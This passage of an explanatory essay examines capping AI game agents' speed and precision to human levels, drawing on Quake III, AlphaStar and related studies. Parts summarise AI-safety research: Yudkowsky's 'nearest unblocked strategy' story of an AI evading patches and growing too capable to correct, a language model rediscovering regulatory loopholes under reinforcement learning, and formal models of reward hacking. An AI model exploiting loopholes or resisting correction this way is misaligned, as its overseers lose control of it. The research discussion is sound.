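# Capping an AI agent's speed and precision: where its remaining advantage over humans goes

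## What it means to hold an agent within human limits

Software agents that learn by trial and error can beat the best human players at many video games. Part of their advantage is physical, because they respond sooner than people, issue more precise commands and miss less often. Designers who want such an agent to play on human terms usually limit measurable quantities such as reaction time, action rate and accuracy of aim. An agent under these limits may still win. Researchers disagree about where the remaining advantage comes from, whether better-chosen limits would remove it, and whether setting limits is the right way to make an agent play like a person.

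The AI laboratory DeepMind encountered the problem in Capture the Flag, a team mode of the first-person video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base, and a capture counts only while the team's own flag is there. Tagging an opponent with a handheld gadget sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to win this game on randomly generated maps using only screen pixels and game points. In a tournament with 40 experienced human players, the agents won more often than the humans did. They were also faster and more accurate at tagging. On average, they attempted a tag 258 milliseconds after an opponent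 came into view, compared with 559 for the humans, and 80% of their tags hit, compared with 48%.

So the researchers impaired the finished agents' aim until it was about as accurate as a human's, and had them play a team of scripted bots. The agents won less often than before but still more often than humans did, though their average margin in flags was now similar to the humans'. DeepMind's *Capture the Flag* describes a separate study in which the researchers trained new agents with a built-in lag of 267 milliseconds, comparable to the reaction times reported for human gamers. Strong human players won only 21% of the time against them. Each experiment limited only one ability, so the agents with human-like aim could still fire sooner than people do, and those with the lag could still aim better.

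### Policies, objectives, optimizers and caps

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each available action based on everything the agent has observed so far. In agents like these, a neural network computes the probabilities, so changing the network's weights changes the policy. The objective is the quantity that training is meant to maximize. For AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, the objective was mainly the match result, scored as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

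An optimizer searches for the behaviour that scores highest on an objective. The optimizer here is reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays many games and an algorithm adjusts its weights to make actions followed by better results more probable. A single result per match gives little guidance on thousands of actions, so Jaderberg and colleagues also gave their agents internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag. A second, slower search tuned those rewards to raise the probability of winning. The objective does not measure whether the agent plays like a person.

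A cap is an explicit upper bound on one measured quantity. (A minimum reaction delay counts too, since it bounds how fast the agent can respond.) With caps in place, the optimizer's problem becomes:

maximize J(π) subject to c₁(π) ≤ b₁, c₂(π) ≤ b₂, …, cₖ(π) ≤ bₖ

Here π is the policy, J is the objective, each c is a quantity the designer measures, and each b is the limit on that quantity. An uncapped dimension is any aspect of the agent's behaviour that can vary, can help it score, and is not covered by a cap. The agent's residual advantage is whatever superiority over humans it keeps once the caps are in force.

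One way to cap an agent's speed is to place a filter between its policy and the game that holds back commands beyond an allowance. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a filter that limits AlphaStar to 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. Vinyals told the games site Rock Paper Shotgun that limits over longer periods also keep the average rate reasonable.

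A delay makes the agent act on old information. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (Simmons, De Ath and Everson, 2026) imposes several delays on agents in a simulated spacecraft landing. The agents see the world 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, wait another 60 to 80 milliseconds before a command takes effect, and then need 120 to 150 milliseconds to recover before the next one. The delays vary at random, with occasional long ones, as human reaction times do.

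A designer can reduce an agent's precision by adding noise, which makes some shots go astray, or by setting thresholds that hide small changes from the agent. Simmons and colleagues use thresholds to hide changes in a craft's speed and tilt that a person would fail to notice. However, they leave the rate at which the tilt is changing uncapped. That rate reaches the agent unfiltered, so an agent could in principle recover the true angle by adding it up over time. They raise this possibility but do not report that any agent does it.

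If a cap is in force during training, the optimizer can search for a policy that suits it. In the Capture the Flag test of aim, the cap was imposed after training, so the agent still used a policy it had learned without the cap. This kind of test measures how much the policy depended on the capped ability, but not how well an agent could perform if it were trained under the same cap.

To put a number on a residual advantage, researchers often use Elo, a rating system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins:

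P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Under Elo ratings, equally rated players have an even chance of winning. A 200-point lead gives the stronger player about a 76% chance, and a 400-point lead about 91%. Strong humans won 21% of their games against the delayed Capture the Flag agents, which puts them roughly 230 points below the agents if no games were drawn.

### StarCraft II and the measurement of speed

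Much of the argument over caps concerns StarCraft II. In its usual competitive form, two players each choose one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, then gathers resources, puts up buildings, researches technology and raises an army, all in real time. A player who loses every building loses the game. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, and the screen shows only one region at a time, so they must divide their attention.

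Speed matters a lot because the game lets players control each unit individually in combat. An outnumbered player can win a battle by pulling back damaged units and concentrating fire. Speed is usually measured in actions per minute (APM). Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that a very fast professional can average well over 300 APM for several minutes, with five-second bursts above 600.

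Those figures are less informative than they look, because APM counts a carefully placed attack order the same as one of thirty identical commands issued by holding down a key. Professionals also raise their APM by switching between groups of units without giving any orders. In the professional matches that Korzekwa analysed, APM often peaked at 550 to 600 outside combat but mostly at around 200 to 350 during combat, and many of the higher combat readings included commands for running the base. Two players with the same APM can therefore differ a lot in how many precise, useful commands they give in battle.

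### Human-level and human-like

An agent is human-level if its results fall within the range humans achieve, and human-like if it behaves the way humans do, whatever its results. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which causes a lot of confusion about caps.

An agent can play a game at least as well as a human without playing like one. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that agents trained by reinforcement learning in first-person games often shake the camera rapidly or spin on the spot, which would disorient or tire a human player. In Go, AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, and it estimated that a human would almost never play its famous move 37.

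Conversely, an agent can be human-like and still play badly. An agent trained to copy recordings of human play picks up human habits, but *Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) points out that the quality of the recordings often limits its performance and that it cannot compete with agents trained for reward alone. An agent that faithfully copied beginners, for example, would lose to almost everyone.

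### Why anyone wants human limits

One motive for capping an agent is to make a contest fair. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) starts from the common view that a competition is unfair if one side benefits substantially from circumstances that should not affect the game. Strength, for example, should decide a weightlifting match but not a chess match. The paper separates several dimensions of fairness, and caps mostly address two of them: input fairness, which means both sides receive the same information in the same form, and output fairness, which means both can act with the same speed and precision. In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed terms of this kind for a match between the AI model Grok 5 and the best human team at League of Legends, a team battle game. The model would watch through a camera with normal human vision, and its reaction time and click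 rate would stay within average human capabilities (Sheep Esports, *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team*, 2025).

A researcher may hold an agent's speed constant less for fairness than to measure its decision-making separately, since a win that comes from faster clicking is little evidence of good planning. Some games fix the speed in their rules. In Generals.io, a strategy game on a grid, every player gets one move per half-second turn. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on wins and losses alone, and it beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18. A higher permitted action rate cannot explain those results. But the matches still don't fully isolate decision-making, because the agent's network also receives an exact record of the opponent's army and territory totals over the last 512 turns,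 which a human would have to remember.

The remaining reason to cap an agent is to make it one that people can predict and match. This matters most when the agent is a teammate, or a stand-in for a human while another agent trains. Simmons and colleagues built their capped agents to stand in for humans during training. In their landing game, one partner fires the main engine and the other fires the side thrusters, and agents that train only with each other tend to settle on private conventions that a newcomer does not share.

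Twenty novices, the capped agents and a set of uncapped agents each flew the craft alone, to test whether the caps made the agents play more like humans. The novices pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, the capped agents 1.62 times and the uncapped agents 6.12 times. On a combined measure of 22 features of play, the capped agents were 4.12 from the humans and the uncapped agents 7.41, while two random halves of the human group were about 1.19 apart. The caps therefore brought the agents closer to human play, but a gap remained. On a few features, the caps moved the agents further from human play. For example, the novices and the uncapped agents left all the controls alone about 45% of the time, but the capped agents did so only 31% of the time. The sample was small, and whether agents trained with these partners work better with people has yet to be tested.

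People with these different motives can judge the same result differently. Suppose a capped agent keeps winning because it plans better than any human. A researcher measuring decision-making imposed the caps to expose exactly that advantage. A tournament organiser would probably accept the result too, but someone who wanted a sparring partner that plays like a person would count it as a failure. Whether the caps have worked depends on their purpose, and critics and defenders of the same experiment sometimes have different purposes in mind.

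### The disputed claim

The disputed claim is that, under any finite list of caps, a strong enough optimizer rewarded only for winning will keep some advantage over humans, and that it will do so by using uncapped dimensions to play in ways that people cannot or do not.

Part of this claim is close to true by definition. If the caps hold every listed quantity to human levels and the agent still wins, something off the list must be giving it an advantage. That could be good judgement, which is also uncapped. The disagreement is over whether an advantage must always remain, and whether it must take an inhuman form, such as flawless timing within the permitted rate, or might instead be better strategy that a person could study and adopt. The claim also covers any list of caps, and one list's failure does not show that every list will fail. Equally, a list that worked against one agent may not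 work against a stronger one.

There are four views of what it means to hold an agent within human limits. The first is that caps never fully work, because the optimizer gains an advantage wherever no cap applies, and blocking one route leads it to the "nearest unblocked strategy", the most similar option the rule doesn't cover. The second is that caps are enough if designers choose them carefully and with advice from people who know the game, and that what an agent achieves under such caps is a legitimate win. The third replaces separate limits with a statistical standard, under which an agent is human-like to the extent that its choices are close to those in recordings of human play, measured, for instance, with a model trained to predict what humans do. The fourth is that an agent is human-like if the people who watch it, or play with or against it, take its behaviour for a person's.

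## The view that a capped optimizer gains wherever no cap applies

The main argument against relying on caps comes from AI safety research. In *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on the website Arbital, the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warns against trying to make an AI safe by forbidding bad behaviours one at a time. He argues that an AI that cannot use its preferred plan will tend to adopt the most similar plan that the ban doesn't cover. A cap bans play above some speed or accuracy, so the warning seems to apply to game-playing agents. It applies only in part, because the advantage an agent gains after a cap may have little in common with the one it lost.

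### A sequence of patches and evasions

Yudkowsky imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined as a property of human brain states. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As the programmers improve it, it can consider more plans, and it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points from the score of any outcome in which the AI administers heroin. When it gets slightly smarter, it plans to use cocaine instead. They add penalties for the other prohibited drugs, and it plans to research a new drug that carries no penalty.

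The programmers now stop naming drugs and penalize the AI for forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone. The AI then plans to build a separate machine to do it. When they rule out machines, it plans to pay humans, and when they rule that out, it plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. After they penalize persuasion, it goes back to the garbage, and all seems well until it becomes too capable for anyone to edit against its will. Then it finds that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

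In general terms, let Uᵢ be what the AI maximizes in round i, and Xᵢ its best available plan. The programmers dislike Xᵢ, so they add a penalty Pᵢ that lowers the score of every plan in a forbidden class:

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

For a while, the best plan under the new score looks acceptable. But once the AI can conceive of more plans, the best one becomes Xᵢ₊₁, which differs from Xᵢ just enough to escape the penalty. A larger penalty would not help, because Xᵢ₊₁ never incurs it.

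*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a later post on the problem, explains why the replacement tends to be similar to the forbidden behaviour. The AI attempted that behaviour because it scored well, and similar behaviours probably score well too. In the post's example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, its owner forbids breaking white vases, and the robot breaks a blue one on the next run.

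Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, ran an experiment much like Yudkowsky's story. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write plans that scored well under simulated regulations. Whenever a plan succeeded through a loophole, they added a rule closing it, and later plans that broke the rule received no reward. They continued for 100 rounds in five environments. Scores in most environments peaked early, but the model kept finding loopholes to the end. Many of the later, low-scoring plans followed the wording of the new rules while keeping the old mechanism. A second language model simulated the consequences of each plan, so the experiment is evidence about how such a search behaves, not about real institutions.

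### The three preconditions, applied to human limits

Yudkowsky expects evasions to keep recurring only under three preconditions. One is that the AI chooses plans by their consequences, or runs some other search that can find a similar plan when the original is unavailable. Reinforcement learning that rewards winning is such a search, but it adjusts a policy gradually and may never find the best policy the caps allow. If the designer caps an agent only after training, as in the Capture the Flag test of aim, no search takes place under the cap.

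A comparison by Liu and colleagues gives some idea of how much the search contributes. They took 32 real regulations, removed the amendments that regulators had later made to close loopholes, and counted how many of those loopholes each method rediscovered. The model trained by reinforcement learning found 61%. Without training, the same model found 43% when it saw a growing list of patches and 54% when it wrote many plans with no patches. Training helped, but the untrained model could already find most of what the trained one found.

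Yudkowsky's next precondition is that the search takes place in a rich domain. A companion entry, *rich domain*, defines a domain as rich relative to human intelligence if people cannot search through all the best strategies or easily prove from the known rules that some event is impossible. Noughts and crosses, as a pure game of logic, is not rich. If an agent dislikes the centre square, its designers can check every other square and confirm that none is a disguised centre. The real world is at the other extreme. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* points out that even a chess player has options outside the rules of chess, such as annoying the opponent, bribing the referees or switching pieces when nobody is looking.

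A video game falls between these extremes. An agent that can only send commands to StarCraft cannot bribe anyone, and a filter that allows at most 22 actions in five seconds will always enforce that limit. But nobody can check every way of using those 22 actions, and some may defeat the designer's purpose. For example, the limit as stated would let an agent send all 22 within one second and then wait. Simmons and colleagues left a similar gap by not filtering how fast their simulated spacecraft tilts.

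How long the patching lasts seems to depend on how rich the domain is and how strong the searcher is. When Liu and colleagues planted loopholes in artificial regulations, discoveries levelled off much sooner than they did with real regulations. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on training a language model, describes an agent assigned to find ways to cheat on coding tasks. The developers continued the process until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. The patching ended there, but only for that agent. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run in which developers kept auditing the tasks as the AI system grew more capable, and made 305 fixes across 114 code repositories. Some fixes removed leaked answers, but others repaired broken tasks, so the total overstates the number of evasions.

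The remaining precondition is that the designers cannot specify exactly what they want. Yudkowsky contrasts this with chess, where even good players cannot always identify the winning move, but a program can have an exact definition of a won position, so nobody has to keep patching that definition. Happiness has no such definition. He suggests that people underestimate the difficulty because a single word can stand for something very complicated. For example, "poisonous" sounds simple, but the set of molecules it covers is highly irregular.

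"Human-like" is a word of the same kind. But winning at StarCraft is as well defined as winning at chess, so this precondition can hold only for the limits on the agent's play, not for its objective. The penalties in the happiness story make up for a bad goal, while the caps in a match add a separate wish about how the agent should reach a goal that has nothing wrong with it. If an organiser wants only equal click rates, a cap on click rate expresses that wish completely, and an agent that wins by other means has not evaded anything. The argument is persuasive when the caps stand in for a broader idea of human play that the designer cannot write down.

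### Near copies and different abilities

The argument fits human limits most loosely in how closely the replacement resembles the original. Yudkowsky's AI replaces heroin with cocaine, and the robot replaces a white vase with a blue one. Some responses to a cap might be just as similar to what they replace. An agent with a reaction delay could learn to predict where an opponent will appear and fire in advance, which would recover part of what it lost to the delay. But an agent that can no longer win fights by speed might instead win the match by coordinating attacks on three fronts, which has almost nothing in common with fast reactions except that it also leads to victory.

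A broader idea from the same group of articles covers this case better. The article *patch resistant* calls a problem patch-resistant if most simple fixes will "just regenerate it somewhere else", which need not be anywhere near the original. Such a problem may still be solvable. This broader claim is easier to defend for game agents but less useful to a designer, because if the advantage can reappear in any ability that helps to win, the last cap gives little guidance about where to look next. When evasions are near copies, the designer knows to look just outside the boundary of the last cap and can often deal with them by defining the capped quantity more carefully.

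The difference also matters for the remedy proposed in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, which is for the AI to treat its patches as examples and infer the general rule behind them. After several bans on breaking vases of different colours, it might conclude that it should not break any vase. It would be much harder to infer from bans on breaking vases, vacuuming the cat and bleaching paintings that it should not imprison small children, and the post leaves open whether an AI could do so. Its author later commented that they no longer really agreed with the post.

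One commenter was hopeful because neural networks tend to learn simple rules that generalize, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. Another replied that this helps only when the intended rule is the simpler one. If people deliver rewards by pressing a button, the simplest rule that fits the evidence may be that button presses are what matters. For a capped agent, inferring a limit on rapid bursts from a limit on average speed would be like generalizing from some vases to others. Inferring a human limit on divided attention from caps on speed and aim would be closer to generalizing from vases to children.

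### Three effects of a cap

The claim that an optimizer "gains" where no cap applies conflates three effects that capping one ability can have on the others. One is that the other advantages may remain as they were. An agent that reacts quickly and aims well still aims well after a cap on its reactions, and it can keep winning without any change in its aim.

Effort may also shift to the other abilities and strengthen them. This effect makes the view distinctive, because the cap then creates an advantage that was smaller or absent before. Finally, the other advantages may lose value because they depended on the capped ability. For example, perfect control of individual soldiers is worth less to a player who can command only a few of them before the battle ends.

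A cap on speed shifts an agent's effort to other abilities only if they share a limited resource with speed or can substitute for it. The shared resource might be training time, the capacity of the neural network, or the commands available during play. A cap on action rate can itself make commands scarce and force the agent to choose between fighting and running its base. Abilities are substitutes when having less of one makes more of the other worth having. An agent that wins every battle by fast control may have little use for a larger army, but once a cap makes the battles close, extra soldiers become valuable.

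Economists worked out much of this for human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on their students' scores in tests of basic skills. If teaching basic skills and encouraging creative thinking compete for a teacher's effort, this incentive draws effort away from creative thinking. If doing one makes the other easier, the incentive increases effort on both. If doing one makes the other neither easier nor harder, effort on creative thinking doesn't change. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, summarize the distinction in terms of marginal cost, the cost of a little more effort. Tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of the other, and complements if effort on one lowers the marginal cost of the other.

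Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyse outright bans. Their employer can forbid some kinds of personal business at work but cannot limit the time a worker spends on the kinds that remain. In their model, the worker's total hours and the time spent on each permitted private activity depend only on the rate of pay. When the employer bans one private activity, all the time it took goes to the employer's own task, even if a similar private activity is still permitted, because each extra hour on the employer's task earns the same amount while private activities have diminishing returns. Effort drawn from a shared budget therefore moves when one activity is banned, but not necessarily to the nearest alternative.

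Two formal models of AI rely on the same mechanism, but in them effort moves away from whatever the goal or evaluation leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider an AI whose goal mentions only some of the things people care about, in a world where limited resources force trade-offs among all of them. They prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, everything the goal leaves out is at its minimum. Otherwise the AI could reduce an unmentioned item slightly and use the freed resources to improve a mentioned one. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model an agent that divides a fixed budget among many aspects of quality, only some of which affect its evaluation. The agent spends less on the unevaluated aspects than its designer would want. Wang and Huang compare the usual response, patching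 one exploit after another, to whack-a-mole.

In both models, the agent puts effort into what the designer measures because that earns reward. A cap removes the reward for going beyond a certain level of the measured quantity, so the agent shifts effort away from it. The models also apply more directly to human-likeness. An objective of winning leaves out human habits such as pausing or looking around, so if those habits use up anything that could help to win, an optimizer has a reason to drop them. Wang and Huang add that the neglect is less severe when the same effort improves several aspects at once. If speed and precision come from the same training, then an agent that invests less in speed because of a cap may lose some precision too.

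### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these effects combine. Suppose that a player's strength depends on speed s, precision p and coordination c:

strength = 3√s + 2√p + √c

The square roots give each ability diminishing returns. A human has 1 unit of each ability, for a strength of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The agent has 14 units to divide among the three, so s + p + c = 14. At the best division, a small increase in any ability adds the same amount of strength, since otherwise the agent could get stronger by shifting some of its units from one ability to another. That condition gives 9 units of speed, 4 of precision and 1 of coordination, for a strength of 9 + 4 + 1 = 14.

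Now the designer caps speed at the human level of 1. This frees 8 units, which the optimizer divides between precision and coordination in the ratio 4 to 1. If the designer then also caps precision at 1, the optimizer puts all the remaining units into coordination.

| Caps in force | Speed | Precision | Coordination | Strength | Lead over the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 4 | 1 | 14 | 8 |
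| Speed at 1 | 1 | 10.4 | 2.6 | 11.06 | 5.06 |
| Speed and precision at 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 8.46 | 2.46 |

Each cap shrinks the agent's total lead, but the agent's uncapped abilities grow. By the last row, the agent's entire lead comes from coordination, although a comparison before any caps would have shown the agent and the human to be equal in coordination.

The lead shrinks because the freed units go to less productive uses. An extra unit is worth about 0.5 at the uncapped optimum, 0.31 after the first cap and 0.14 after the second. A cap can never raise the maximum strength an optimizer can reach, since every policy that satisfies the cap was already available without it. A capped optimizer can therefore gain in a single uncapped ability, but not in overall strength.

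In the same example, suppose the designer caps the speed of a finished agent and does not retrain it. The agent still has 4 units of precision and 1 of coordination, so its strength is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 and its lead is 2. Retraining raises the lead to 5.06, so the other 3.06 comes from moving effort away from speed. With both caps on the finished agent, its strength is 6 and its lead disappears. A designer who ran only that test would conclude that the two caps were enough, but an agent trained under them would still have a lead.

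These results depend on the shared budget. If the agent could develop each ability separately, up to 9, 4 and 1 units, a cap on speed would free nothing for the others. Its lead would be 2 with or without retraining, and a second cap, on precision, would end it.

Capping one ability can be enough to remove an agent's advantage when its abilities depend on each other. Suppose strength is the smaller of speed and precision, because a command has to be both timely and accurate to be useful. An agent with 4 units of each has a strength of 4, while a human with 1 unit of each has a strength of 1. If the agent's speed is capped at 1, its strength also falls to 1, and no amount of extra precision will raise it.

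The agent's lead also depends on what the designer caps. In the original example, cutting the agent's whole budget to the human's total of 3 units would leave it with a strength of 6.48, a smaller lead than the two separate caps allow. The remaining lead of 0.48 comes from dividing the 3 units better than the human does. None of these numbers describes a real agent, and a third cap would eliminate the lead only because the example has just three abilities. Real games may have many more, and designers might not be able to list them all.

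### Christiano's reply

Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work within categories of strategies that people have actively approved, rather than choose from all conceivable strategies except those on a forbidden list. By that standard, a set of caps is a forbidden list, since it permits any way of playing that stays under the bounds.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on Arbital that the concern was basically sensible, but he saw it as a reason to reject designs in which an AI pursues an explicit, directly defined goal. A system that maximizes such a goal minus some listed exceptions "looks totally doomed" to him, for many reasons besides this one. He argued that anyone who wants something they cannot define explicitly has to build a system that does not maximize an explicit definition. He did not expect the nearest unblocked strategy to be much of a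 problem in practice, because he thought reasonable people would mostly be exploring other designs.

Yudkowsky had trouble finding a point on which he and Christiano clearly disagreed. His best guess was that they disagreed about whether advanced AI systems would choose actions by their consequences, or maximize anything over a rich space of options. Yudkowsky expected that they would, and thought Christiano would say no and point to approval agents, which choose the actions that a human overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that approval agents would also turn out to maximize something over a rich space once someone specified them in more detail. He also said he would edit the article to make clear that the problem depends on such maximizing, in a domain where people cannot write down their values precisely.

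An agent trained to win under a set of caps has an explicit goal with listed exceptions, which is the structure Christiano rejected. His objection is weaker in a game, where the designer can define victory exactly and a failure does little harm. It applies more directly to a designer who wants human-like play, which nobody has defined explicitly. On Christiano's reasoning, that designer should stop adding caps and change what the agent optimizes. If Yudkowsky is right, that change will not be enough by itself, because an agent that maximizes its resemblance to recorded players, or the approval of observers, still searches a rich space for whatever scores best.

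## The view that well-chosen caps are enough

Defenders of caps can accept Yudkowsky's warning about AI in the real world and still think that games are different. An agent in a game affects the match only through the commands it sends, and it receives only the information the game provides. If a few measurable quantities cover every physical difference between the agent and a person, a designer can cap each one. Any remaining advantage must then come from the agent's decisions, and defenders see no reason to remove that.

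AlphaStar is a well-documented attempt to set such caps. DeepMind's first limits left the agent with an advantage in battle that did not show in its average speed. The team later replaced them with stricter limits that professional players helped choose.

### The case for a short list

AlphaStar's interface shows that the list of caps might be short. The agent receives a list of the units and buildings it can see. It sends back commands that specify what to do, which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before looking again. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that it has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, but they all go through this interface, where a designer can record every observation and command with its exact time. The designer then has four physical advantages to limit: how much the agent sees at once, how soon it responds, how often it acts and how precisely it aims.

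Designers can set a cap well below the limit of human ability, so they don't need to know exactly where that limit is. Korzekwa suggests looking for the lowest speed at which professionals still win. Among the winners Korzekwa analyzed, the lowest peak speed in combat was 215 APM over five seconds, though Korzekwa may have missed a faster burst in the same match. An agent that never exceeded that rate would fight no faster than someone who has won a professional match, so speed alone could hardly explain its victories.

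Designers can also correct their mistakes. They can let professionals play against the agent, ask what felt unfair, and tighten the limits. In a game, the harm from a bad cap is a lost match, and the agent, unlike the AI in Yudkowsky's story, can't stop its designers from changing the interface.

Korzekwa argues that people who want to follow the progress of AI already know that computers are fast, so they should care more about an agent that makes better decisions than about one that wins through speed or by keeping track of more things at once. For them, a win under caps is a success. Vinyals and colleagues add that StarCraft's designers had human limits in mind, so an agent without those limits is in effect playing a different game.

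### The matches of December 2018

AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against other versions of itself. On 12 December 2018 it beat the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0. TLO normally plays Zerg but used Protoss, the only race the agent could play. A week later, after more training, AlphaStar beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the world's strongest Protoss players, by the same score.

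DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January 2019, when its announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019), presented the agent as slower than its opponents. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute across the matches, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to respond to what it saw. It could see every visible part of the map at once, without moving a camera, but it shifted its attention from place to place about 30 times a minute, much as the professionals did. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not through its click rate, reactions or wider view.

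All of these figures are averages, which can hide short bursts of speed. Five days later, DeepMind updated the post to clarify that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

Korzekwa examined the bursts in the replays. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar again had lower action rates, averaging 180 APM to MaNa's 270 and reaching 495 in its fastest five seconds to his 615. But MaNa reached his peaks early on, by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game. It kept its army bunched together, picked off the most vulnerable enemies first, lifted others off the ground with a special ability, and then sent units to attack MaNa's workers.

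In the five games against MaNa, Korzekwa found 14 cases in which the agent averaged more than 400 APM for five seconds of combat, and six in which it averaged more than 500 for over five seconds. During these bursts it was perfectly accurate and wasted no commands. Professionals usually peak at 200 to 350 APM in combat, and Korzekwa could not confirm that any had exceeded 400 to 450 in combat orders alone.

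AlphaStar seems to have saved much of its allowance of actions for the moments when speed mattered most. That looks like the evasion Yudkowsky describes, since the agent stayed within a limit on how often it acted and gained from choosing when to act. But the replays do not show that the limit caused this, because an agent with no limit might also act fastest in battle, where speed is most useful.

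Korzekwa judged by eye which moments counted as combat, and the software that measured APM seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, a large error for five-second windows. The gap between AlphaStar and the professionals is probably too large for those errors to explain. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but that the question was harder to settle than many critics thought.

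Speed alone cannot explain AlphaStar's wins, because earlier StarCraft bots could issue tens of thousands of actions a minute and, according to Vinyals and colleagues, had not beaten even strong casual players. AlphaStar must have made much better decisions than those bots. The December matches don't show whether its decisions were good enough to beat MaNa at human speed.

A defender of caps would say that DeepMind measured the wrong quantity and should have limited precise commands over short periods. That is a reasonable answer. A designer can easily record what an agent does, but the replays showed how hard it is to find the right human figure to compare it with. Korzekwa had a complete list of both players' commands and still struggled to separate careful combat orders from less precise but important ones, and both from useless clicking.

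### The camera and the revised limits

On the day of the announcement, MaNa played a live game against a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map, as people do. He won by exploiting the agent's failure to manage its units sensibly.

DeepMind had trained two new agents, one with the camera and one without, and the camera agent was almost as strong on DeepMind's internal leaderboard. This is good evidence that the camera was not a serious handicap, but it is little evidence about speed, because the comparison did not vary how fast the agents could act.

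Korzekwa suspected that the camera version lost to MaNa mainly because it handled the camera badly and had trained for only half as long as the agents that beat him in December. Training time made a large difference, since agents with about as much training as the camera version lost 94% of their games against the December agents. But the camera version also seemed less willing to split its forces, perhaps because it could no longer watch distant parts of the map at the same time. If so, the camera made it harder for the agent to fight in several places at once, an ability that nobody had capped directly. One game is too little evidence to separate these explanations, and MaNa may instead have found a weakness that all the agents shared.

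For its next test, on StarCraft's online ranking system, DeepMind worked out the conditions with professional players and employees of Blizzard, the game's publisher. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that no idea of fairness in real-time matches between people and computers is universally accepted.

Under the new conditions, the agent could see only limited information about enemy units outside its camera view, such as their position and owner, and could place buildings only within that view. Each camera move also counted as one of the 22 actions it was allowed every five seconds, which left fewer for fighting.

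The limit of 22 actions is less strict than its equivalent of 264 a minute, which sounds slow for a professional, would suggest. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a second post that shares its main title with the January announcement, explains that a single agent action can combine selecting units, choosing a command and picking a target. The game's own counter may record that as three actions, so the limit could allow up to 792 APM by that measure, even before counting duplicate actions, which are exempt. In practice the agent seems to have been much slower. Korzekwa looked at replays from people who believed they had played AlphaStar on the ladder, and found peaks of no more than 380 APM, none in combat.

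AlphaStar's reaction delay was a looser constraint than its action limit. The agent took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it observed, because of network latency and computing time. It also decided in advance when to look again, and waited 370 milliseconds on average. An event at a random point in a gap of that length goes unseen for an average of 185 milliseconds, which would bring the typical reaction delay to about 300 milliseconds. But this delay was not a fixed cap, because the agent chose the length of each gap and could look more often when it expected a fight.

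The interface also gave AlphaStar some abilities that people lack. It could select any group of its units directly, and it could target places outside the camera view more accurately than a human can, although its aim within the view was coarser. It also received information that a person must infer or remember, such as when a visible enemy unit could attack again. Vinyals and colleagues did not cap the agent's extra freedom in selecting and targeting, but they report that it did not seem to exploit that freedom, which they attribute to its training on human games.

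TLO helped design the limits and approved the result. He wrote that AlphaStar's control was excellent and precise but did not feel superhuman, at least not beyond what a person could theoretically achieve. When he attacked in several places at once, it sometimes missed something. His opinion is well informed, since he had also played the December version, but not independent, because he was on the team and co-wrote the paper. He also judged AlphaStar against what a person could theoretically achieve, which is a more generous standard than what the best players actually do.

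### The result on the ladder

In 2019, AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to take part but did not know which opponent was the agent, though some worked it out afterwards. In its final evaluation it played 30 games with each race and won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. Its ratings placed it above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server.

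Vinyals and colleagues compared its speed with that of human players in these games. They used StarCraft's count of effective actions per minute, which is meant to exclude redundant commands. The middle column below gives the rate that each exceeded only 0.1% of the time.

| Race | Player | Average | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | AlphaStar | 183 | 487 | 571 |
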